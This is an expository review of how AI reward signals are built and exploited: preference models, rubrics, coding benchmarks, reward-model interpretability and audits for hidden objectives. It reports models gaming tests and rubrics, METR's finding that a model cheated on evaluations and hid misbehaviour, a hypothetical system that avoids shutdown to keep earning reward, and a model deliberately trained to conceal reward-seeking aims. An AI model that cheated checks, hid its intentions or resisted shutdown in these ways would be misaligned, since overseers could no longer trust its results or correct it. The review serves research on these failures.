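There is some evidence that people choose this way. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), W. Bradley Knox and colleagues tested models of choice on real human preferences. They found that changes in the value of states during a clip helped predict people's choices better than the clip's total reward alone.

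### Where a policy could get stuck

Marklund and colleagues expect this problem when a policy cannot often return to the states people want most but can easily stay in or return to a promising state with low reward. In the 2026 AAAI version of their paper, they give an example from the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. They point to a video of one of the policies that exploited Ibarz and colleagues' reward models. The learned reward is high as the policy climbs the ladder, and the policy then stays on the top rung.

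The video is good evidence that rewarding the means can stop a policy from reaching the end. It is weaker evidence that human foresight produced the reward, because most of the Atari runs used no human labels.

Their other examples are hypothetical. A therapist treating obsessive handwashing may ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI therapist trained on professionals' choices between transcripts could learn to score each short success highly. Because a cured patient leaves and provides no further reward, the AI might keep asking for one-minute successes forever. Similarly, if people want a system to shut down and its reward model rewards steps *towards* shutdown, the system may stay on to keep taking those steps.

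The theorem about small values of β applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave experiments in realistic settings to future work. They also think real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. The problem seems to matter less for a chatbot that receives one score for each complete answer than for a system that earns reward step by step over a long task, because the chatbot has no intermediate state in which to keep collecting reward.

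### Miriam's flu vaccination

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (Paul de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a woman, Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she does not want the flu. A utility score can record how much she values being vaccinated and how much she values being free of flu, but not that she values the vaccination *because* it protects her from flu. A system that is given only her choice might treat being vaccinated as rewarding in itself, and it would then have no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid flu.

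De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating the value of an outcome o from what it is worth in itself, r(o), and what it changes:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

Impact(o, x) is the expected value associated with x if o happens, minus the expected value if o does not happen. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, avoiding it is worth 0, and the injection itself is worth −1. If vaccination lowers her risk of flu from 10 percent to 4 percent, its impact is −4 − (−10) = 6, and its total value is 6 − 1 = 5.

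If Miriam is already immune, the impact is 0 and the vaccination is worth −1. A painless nasal spray that lowered her risk to 2 percent would be worth 8. Both values can be calculated from the formula without another label from Miriam. A score of 5 for "vaccinated" alone isn't enough to calculate either, and a policy trained on that score might vaccinate her repeatedly.

A network could learn some of this without storing any reasons. If graders had compared vaccinations of immune and vulnerable people, it could learn to score the two differently. But the labels would have to cover many such cases. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that preferences could represent these relationships only with an impractically large set of possible states.

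Knowing the reasons also helps to predict judgements that nobody has made. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten things that nearly everyone cares about. In principle, this could help with cases like Yudkowsky's molecular smileys. But de Font-Reaulx reports no experiment, and he leaves open what a system should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless.

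### Modelling how people choose

The most direct remedy is to train on a more realistic model of how people choose. Knox and colleagues' version scores a clip by its regret, or how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), they give an example of two clips that each lose 2 points, so a model that only adds up rewards treats them as equal. They suspect that most readers would prefer one of the clips, and the regret model ranks that one higher. In a 2022 study, they found that the regret model did better than the usual one on real human preferences.

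An action's advantage is the negative of its regret. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of about −2.12 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so using advantage as the reward penalizes staying. Marklund and colleagues accept that rewarding with the exact advantage function preserves the best policies, but they also cite Knox and colleagues' finding that policies performed poorly when the learned reward only approximated that function.

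Advantage also depends on people's beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. A system that learns from this person's judgements of advantage may learn to reward moving left into the wall.

Marklund and Van Roy's method learns a reward function and a value function together, then trains the policy only on the reward function. The false belief about the wall ends up in the value function, where it does no harm. They prove that the method recovers a person's goals even from choices based on mistaken beliefs, as long as the person chooses by bootstrapped return. It also works if people ignore the future, because the learned value function can then be 0 everywhere. It can fail if people choose by advantage and have false beliefs.

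They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One knew that the walls were solid, while the other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that ended in the same place made learning faster because the values of the end states cancelled out.

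The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumed, so the test provides little evidence about real graders. The remaining error could also matter, since overestimating the reward of the instrumental goal by 0.11 on the same 0-to-1 scale would be enough to trap the policy in the three-state example with ε = 1/15 and M = 20. When the compared clips are single steps from the same state, as in Marklund and colleagues' theorem, the reward does not affect the choices at all, so even a better model of choice could not recover the reward from those choices alone.

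### Recording reasons

Developers could also ask graders why they preferred an output. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes DROPJ, a method in which users compare imagined clips and can give several safety reasons for a choice. DROPJ incorporates the reasons into the preference labels and then trains a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. This may improve the labels, but the reward model still outputs a score without the reasons behind it.

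Other projects use generative reward models, which write an explanation along with their verdict. Since most preference data contains no explanations, *GRAM-R²* (2025) trains a language model on about 40,500 examples that include them and uses it to write explanations for a million existing labels. Such a model could write a sensible explanation of why Alice chose vegetables, but anything it wrote about whether she likes them would be a guess.

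*Judging the Justification* (2026) also rewards the quality of the explanation. It gives each judgement a total score of

(O + λQ) / (1 + λ)

where O is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, Q is the quality of the explanation, and λ is between 0 and 1. If Q also runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.5, a matching verdict with a worthless explanation scores 0.67, and a mismatched verdict with a perfect explanation scores 0.33. The rule guarantees that a matching verdict always ranks higher. A good explanation therefore cannot overturn a label, even if it shows that the label favoured a means that no longer served its end.

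Edelman and colleagues want to change what developers collect. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent how values support one another and why people hold them. Health might appear in such a model as something a parent wants in order to be present for their children. They do not think unstructured written principles are enough, because a principle such as "be helpful" does not settle whether a chatbot should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. But in their own comparison of approaches, they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

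Klingefjord and colleagues tried a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, and excludes criteria that are merely means to something else. Some people who began by citing the Bible ended up with criteria such as whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations, and these judgements formed a graph.

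In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people accept the method, but it does not show that the interviews separated means from ends correctly. The method also produces only the graph, so it does not test how a policy trained on those values would behave.

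## Tests and rubrics: criteria written out as rewards

Developers can write a criterion down and use it directly as the reward, instead of inferring it from interviews or choices. In 2025 and 2026 they mostly did this with tests for code and with rubrics for answers that no program can check. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached.

A test is a small program that runs the policy's code and checks the result. People value a program that works, but the criterion is that it passes the test. A test checks only what its author thought to check, and it can pass a broken program or fail a working one. Even so, Wang and colleagues note that developers often assume test-based rewards are safe from reward hacking because the result doesn't depend on a grader's patience or taste.

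### Tests that reject working programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. Each is based on an issue that the project's programmers have since fixed. A model receives the issue description and the code from before the fix, and must change the code without seeing the tests. Its change must pass the tests that the old code failed, as well as older tests that check whether everything else still works. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removing the faulty ones. Epoch AI once described the remaining error rate as relatively low.

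OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the benchmark's problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests requires a function with a particular name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for functionality beyond what the description asked for. One problem comes from a change that fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three although the description mentions only one.

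The figure of 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed. Still, at least about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, are flawed. If nobody could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and the best models, helped somewhat by memory, had already reached 80.9. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out. It knew the parameter from the project's release notes. The score therefore depended partly on what a model had already read as well as on how well it could program.

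These tests were adequate for their original purpose, which was to let programmers check fixes they had just written. For that purpose, it does no harm if a test depends on the function names in the fix. The same test is a bad criterion for other people's solutions, because a correct solution may use different names.

SWE-bench Verified only measures models, but a similar test used as a reward would also shape what they learn to do. In GRPO, a common training method, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. Suppose it writes eight working programs and the test rejects them all because they don't use the function name it requires. Every program gets 0, so the policy learns nothing from them. If one program happens to use the required name, it gets 1 and the average is 0.125. That program is 0.875 above average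 and the seven equally good ones are 0.125 below, so training makes the policy more likely to guess names.

### Passing without a working program

Auditing problems that a model usually fails is a poor way to find tests that are too easy. OpenAI found more such tests in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision counted 200. Some of the faulty tests let incomplete fixes pass. This was the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents' review named it for 4.1 percent. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI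 coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks.

A capable model may find ways to pass a test that have nothing to do with the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this when it tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate comes from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had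 tested with the same set-up.

When METR scored the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

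The usual rule may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The 270-hour figure, which is based on accepting every pass as valid, is much harder to believe. METR considers none of the three figures robust, but it judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also warns that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. Since METR did not study how OpenAI trained the model, its results don't show that test-based rewards caused the cheating.

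METR also saw signs that the model concealed misbehaviour, partly in incidents OpenAI reported to METR. It found this reassuring in one way, because the misbehaviour was obvious enough for people to catch. If a later model showed much less of it, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. It therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions there. "No cheating detected" is also just a criterion, and a model could satisfy it by cheating less or by hiding its cheating better.

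Wang and colleagues think a model that has learned to treat the evaluator as separate from the task may go on to conceal its intentions elsewhere, even after later safety training. They base this on other researchers' experiments. Their own theory, that a score compresses what people care about, explains why a policy would exploit a weak test, but it gives much less reason to expect deception on unrelated tasks.

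### From a list of criteria to a reward

Sometimes a test is impossible or would do damage. No program can check whether medical advice is sound, and testing whether a customer-service agent can issue refunds would require issuing a second refund. In such cases, developers often have a language model judge the response using a rubric.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that a judge's two kinds of error have different consequences. Failing a good attempt leads to a retry, but passing a bad one can put a broken agent into use. They had a language model rewrite a rubric repeatedly until verdicts based on it agreed better with known outcomes. On customer-service tasks, the rate of wrongly passed attempts was 11.5 percent with the new rubric and 17.3 percent with a generic one. They describe this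 as about half as many, but it is a reduction of one third, a difference of three attempts.

A rubric becomes a reward by adding up points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a study of medical advice from September 2026, gives the usual formula:

reward = (sum of wᵢ × sᵢ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Criteria for bad behaviour have negative weights, and the result cannot go below 0 or above 1.

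One of the study's training cases is a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. An answer gets 8 points for stating that the pain came after a car accident, which the patient has just said, and 7 for mentioning whiplash or muscle strain. Together, these are worth more than listing urgent warning signs, which gets 10 points.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains why a policy would favor easy criteria. If pᵢ is the probability that the policy meets criterion i, its expected reward is the sum of each pᵢ multiplied by that criterion's share of the weight (ignoring the limits at 0 and 1). For criteria of equal weight, raising pᵢ by 10 percentage points therefore adds the same reward, however hard the improvement is. Deciding correctly how urgently a patient needs care takes clinical reasoning, which a small model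 often gets wrong, while a reminder to drink water is easy to add. If both carry the same weight, the reminder earns the policy more reward for its effort. The researchers call this an argument about the reward, not a proof about what training will do.

### Longer answers and worse advice

They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics and measured it in two ways. "Coverage" is its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, each with a rubric much like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is its score on criteria written by practising physicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model along the way, most of the fall came within the first 50 of 300 steps.

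Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to nearly 12,000. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria. On an existing set of answers, its verdicts scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians' own, against 0.65 for the average physician. Two judges not given the rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66 and 94 percent of the pairs with a clear winner. So the fall is probably real, although no physician or patient rated the new answers.

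The researchers also showed the problem without training anything, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in several ways and scoring them again. The table gives the average change in reward, in points out of 100, under the added-up rubric and two alternatives.

| Edit to the answer | Criteria added up | Same criteria in groups | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
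| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Rewording alone changed the reward by about a point, so the smaller figures mean little. Under the summed rubric, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item scores about 6 points higher, if the two effects add. An answer loses no points for the needless test because no criterion forbids it.

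### Grouping the criteria

The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. In a hypothetical group of four equally weighted criteria worth 100 points in total, the policy makes the right decision about urgency 20 percent of the time and meets each of three easy criteria 90 percent of the time. If the points are simply added, improving any of the four by 10 percentage points raises the expected reward by 2.5 points. If all four must hold, and each succeeds or fails independently, the same improvement in the urgency decision raises the expected reward by 0.1 × 0.9³ of the total, or 7.3 points, while improving an easy criterion raises it by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9², or 1.6 points.

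ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which states when an answer earns nothing for that group, whatever else it contains. In the car accident case, an answer earns nothing for the group on recognising an emergency if it doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation. A language model wrote these descriptions, and the automatic checks covered their structure but not whether they were medically correct.

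| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria added up, plus one about staying relevant | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
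| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the wording of the criteria. Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs, so the evidence for them is weaker than the edited answers suggest. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give one overall score worked as well as ProRubric and is simpler.

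All the trained models in the table still gave less appropriate answers than the untrained one. The reward still adds up the groups' points, so a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying the others. In the car accident case, the group on recognising an emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points. An answer that fails it and satisfies the other three groups still gets 75 percent of the reward.

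A KL penalty strong enough to bring appropriateness back close to its original level also stopped most of the learning, much as Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty worked like stopping early. A model that only learned to imitate ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score, did better, reaching 66.3 for appropriateness with coverage about as high as ProRubric's. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of six moves less than 1 nat from the model that wrote them, so light optimisation against a rubric may have helped here where heavy optimisation hurt. But the model that wrote the answers may simply have been better, and the imitating model lost 5.7 points on a test of medical exam questions.

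*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the collapse to adding up rubric points. An earlier study it cites, by Mahmoud and colleagues, found a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that leave out important kinds of failure. The table supports both explanations. Adding one criterion, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness by 8.2 points even though the rubric points were still added up. Grouping the original criteria raised it by 8.9. Combining ProRubric with the extra criterion gave 43.1, better than either change alone. It is unsurprising that the extra criterion helped, since it is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria, but it was missing from the original lists.

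### Where rubrics have worked

The same summed rewards worked much better in creative and practical writing. The trained model's appropriateness score, based on four general criteria, rose by 16 points, and both judges who saw no rubric overwhelmingly preferred its answers. The researchers don't know why writing differs. On seven benchmarks across medicine, science, dialogue and writing, ordinary rubric training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 39.2 to 45.6, and ProRubric raised it to 46.9.

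Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined a rubric with two other signals. Programs check explicit requirements such as length, and a language model gives the whole answer a single score. With all three on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

(rubric + code checks + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

where α sets how much the overall score counts. Suppose an answer meets 90 percent of the rubric and passes every code check but rambles, so that its overall score is 0.4. With α at 1 its reward is 0.77, and without the overall score it would be 0.95.

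They trained four models with this reward, and all four improved on all five benchmarks, with average gains of 4.7 to 8.7 points. Language models judged some of the benchmarks, but programs checked whether responses followed explicit instructions on others. On IFEval, one of the benchmarks checked by program, the weakest model rose from 57.1 to 69.2 percent. Weng and colleagues' rubrics use the usual method of adding up points, so that method does not always do harm. However, they did not test medical advice or use a second set of expert criteria like the one that exposed the problem in the clinical study.

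Their reward also predicted people's and benchmark designers' preferences about as well as a good trained reward model. On RewardBench v2, a set of answers with known rankings, it scored 85.1, compared with 84.1 for the trained model and 80.0 for the same language model judging without a rubric or code checks. On a second benchmark, it scored 91.1 and the trained model scored 92.8.

### What can be read, and what is missing

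When a reward model has learned its criterion from labels, changing the criterion usually means collecting new labels. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a reward model that takes a written principle as input along with the answers. A developer who wants short replies from a customer-service chatbot and detailed ones from a research assistant can then change a sentence rather than collect new labels.

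Reading the criterion made the clinical failure much easier to diagnose. Anyone can read the 32 criteria for the car accident and see that stating the obvious earns 8 points. Researchers can test an opaque reward model with edited answers, as Stiennon and colleagues did with summaries, but they can't look up which rule raised an edited answer's score.

The result also depends on the judge that applies the written criterion. Using the same wording of physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the one used in training passed many answers on criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as failed. This happened on 28 percent of the criteria for the untrained model's answers and on about 45 percent after training.

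A judge that gives a single overall score can mark an answer down for any flaw it detects, so it doesn't need a complete list of criteria. But the reasons for its score are hard to recover, and judges differ. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the rubric-trained model's answers in nearly every pair with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90 percent. Separate criteria helped explain the disagreement by showing that the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave the extra completeness more weight relative to the added length than GPT-5.6-luna did.

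An opaque reward model trained on physicians' choices might learn to penalise answers that bury a referral, without anyone listing that as a criterion, if the physicians had compared enough such answers. A rubric can penalise them only if someone thinks to write the criterion down, but other people can then check that it is there.

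## What reward models score highest, and a model trained to please them

Anyone with a copy of a reward model, even an opaque one, can run answers through it and see which score highest. Those answers matter most in training, because the policy moves towards them. Benchmarks usually check only which of a few given answers scores higher, so we learn little from them about which answers the model scores highest overall.

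### Every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for the models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2, including emoji and fragments of code. Nine of the ten models were in the top twenty of the RewardBench ranking in January 2025, and the tenth was the best 2-billion-parameter model.

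The same developer trained two of them on the same preference data, one starting from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "love" highest, followed closely by "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs, "Hitler" and words for rape and murder. The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to code, but it scored "homosexuals" second-lowest.

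Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups are overrepresented in answers that graders rejected as unsafe. The graders may have been right to reject those answers, but the reward model may have learned to penalise the words instead of the hostility around them. Developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to be sure.

An odd answer to an odd question is weak evidence, so Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with human choices. On the website EloEverything, visitors choose which of two things, such as a bike lane and sliced bread, to rank higher. The researchers collected 1.8 million of these choices, covering more than 7,000 items, and had the reward models score the same items. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between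 a reward model and the visitors was 0.29, which means that, ignoring ties, their rankings put about 65 percent of pairs in the same order. Between two reward models, the average was 0.55, or about 78 percent of pairs.

"Unconditional love" came first for five of the models, "Sports bra" for one and "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for another. Visitors to EloEverything put "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, and the models ranked it 6,591st. The visitors aren't a representative sample and could follow personal taste, so a reward model that departs from their ranking isn't necessarily wrong. The disagreement among the reward models is harder to dismiss, because developers had trained all ten to stand in for human preferences. All ten also did well on the same benchmark, so doing well on it evidently didn't determine what they would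 score highest.

Asking for the "best" thing instead of the "greatest" made little difference. Asking for the "worst" did not simply reverse the ranking, because some answers, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions. "Depends" is a safe reply to either question, though it names nothing good or bad. The score seems to reflect how well a reply suits the question, which is closer to what graders judge than to how good the named thing is.

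When the question asked for the best thing, nearly all the models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, half of them did the opposite. Christian and colleagues point out that developers ask graders which answer is better but hardly ever which is worse, and that this may leave reward models less sensitive to differences between bad answers.

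They then searched for longer high-scoring answers to the same kinds of question by repeatedly swapping tokens. In the small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" as a single token scored about 4.6. With a pair of asterisks on each side, which chatbots use to mark bold type, it scored 9.0. Given that gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that graders would choose the version with asterisks about 99 percent of the time. Without the one-word limit, the search found an answer ending "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which scored 9.7. OpenAI had warned about this sort of unnatural high-reward region in 2016. A policy that starts out fluent and trains under a KL penalty may never reach it.

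### Love, freedom and the language model underneath

Developers build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text and retraining it on the labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the difference between "love" and "freedom" comes from the original language model.

They tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question and sorted the answers with a word list from psychology. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as success and freedom, and "communion" words concern relationships, such as love and family. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing. The effect was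 medium-sized, but it extended to the highest-scoring answers, where it would influence a policy trained on the scores. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from the Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The original language models differed in the same way before preference training. Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words as answers, and Gemma to communion words.

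To rule out other causes, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical labels and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In their other runs, bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen. Two reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves much of the original language model.

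This is a measurable example of the inductive bias that Yudkowsky said must settle whatever the labels leave open. Few graders have probably ever chosen between an answer that praises love and one that praises freedom, so the labels provide almost no evidence on the question, and the score depends on what the language model learned earlier. Neither answer is a mistake, but a developer who reads the score as a summary of the graders' judgements would be wrong about the source of this part of it. The evidence comes mostly from very short answers, and Christian and colleagues tested their own training only on models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. In the language models themselves, however, the difference between "love" and "freedom" tended to grow with size.

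### How strongly each feature counts

A ranking of single words cannot separate the features of a whole answer. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimated how much each feature contributes to the score. They used the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data in which graders chose the more helpful or harmless answer, and an open reward model with 435 million parameters that had trained on them. GPT-4 marked every text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the "target" features that developers wanted to reward, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were "spoilers". The researchers then fitted the equation

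score = an amount for the prompt + the sum of β × (1 if the text has the feature, 0 if not)

Each feature has its own β, which Revel and colleagues call its feature imprint. It estimates how many points the feature adds when the other listed features stay the same.

Harmlessness had an imprint of 2.09, on a scale where scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2, up from −0.85 in an earlier version of the reward model that had not trained on this data. The imprint of eloquence, a spoiler, fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the score towards what developers wanted, but eloquence still had more than a third of the weight of harmlessness. These imprints are associations, so the figure for eloquence may reflect something else that well-written answers have in common.

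Revel and colleagues also counted how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected. They call this alignment resistance, and it occurred in 26 percent of pairs, down from 43 percent in the earlier version. The next table divides the pairs by whether each version's scores matched the human label. The last column covers only pairs in which GPT-4 marked one answer as more helpful or harmless than the other.

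| Earlier version | After training on the data | Share of pairs | GPT-4 sided with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Matched | 48% | 86% |
| Did not match | Matched | 26% | 74% |
| Did not match | Did not match | 18% | 34% |
| Matched | Did not match | 8% | 47% |

On the pairs where the reward model never matched the human label, GPT-4 agreed with the reward model about two thirds of the time, so this "resistance" may not be a fault in the model. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73 percent of all pairs, and when the researchers read pairs, they often couldn't tell the answers apart either. Many of the mismatches are probably careless or arbitrary labels that the reward model was right not to reproduce. Some may be errors that the reward model and GPT-4 share, since both learned from large collections of text before training on any labels.

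A rewriting test gives clearer evidence of a fault. Another language model changed the tone of 1 percent of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and the share of those pairs in which the score matched the human label fell from 74 to 71 percent. Of the features tested, only positivity had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new mismatch rose by 12 percent if the rejected answer became more positive and by 13 percent if the preferred answer became less positive, so a positive tone by itself raises the score slightly.

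The method finds only the spurious features that someone puts on the list. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, lists length, multiple paragraphs and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates explanations for a reward model's choices and tests them by changing the answers. Using only 50 pairs of answers, it identified six specific features that a policy might exploit in one reward model. Further training on examples aimed at such features made three reward models more robust to superficial cues, with little loss of general accuracy.

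### A model taught what reward models like

If researchers can find out what a reward model scores highly, a capable policy might learn it too. The policy could then aim for whatever it predicts will score highly, in addition to picking up habits that happened to earn reward.

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model to study this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks and colleagues trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it further to hide them. One was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. Another, which Marks and colleagues held out as a test, was that Spanish answers score higher if they contain a colour word.

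A held-out bias, one the model has learned about but never been rewarded for exploiting, can separate a habit from a general aim. A model rewarded for putting chocolate in recipes may keep doing so out of habit, but that habit gives it no reason to put colour words in Spanish answers. If it starts using them after only learning that reward models score them highly, a general aim to do whatever it thinks reward models score highly explains this better. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that has read a lot about colour words in Spanish answers might produce more of them by imitation.

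Marks and colleagues then had teams of researchers audit the model for its hidden objective. According to Kocher and colleagues, some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. Kocher and colleagues' method is much quicker, but it needs a copy of the model from before the special training. It runs both versions on ordinary text, finds the tokens whose scores the training raised most at each position, and counts how often each token recurs. On an open replication of the model, "AI", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "chocolate" were near the top, and the list pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. Using Spanish or multilingual text also produced words about colours. An auditor would learn from this what the training was about, but would still have to find out whether the model acts on it.

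Marks and colleagues set out to produce such a model, so their work bears on whether a policy can aim at the criterion itself, but not on how often ordinary training produces one that does. The model's beliefs about reward models were also false, so a real reward model would presumably not have rewarded it for adding chocolate. A policy that aims at the criterion has to rely on its beliefs about the criterion, which can also be wrong.

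### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same aim in a model that nobody had trained to have it. They used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is any automated process that scores the model's outputs.

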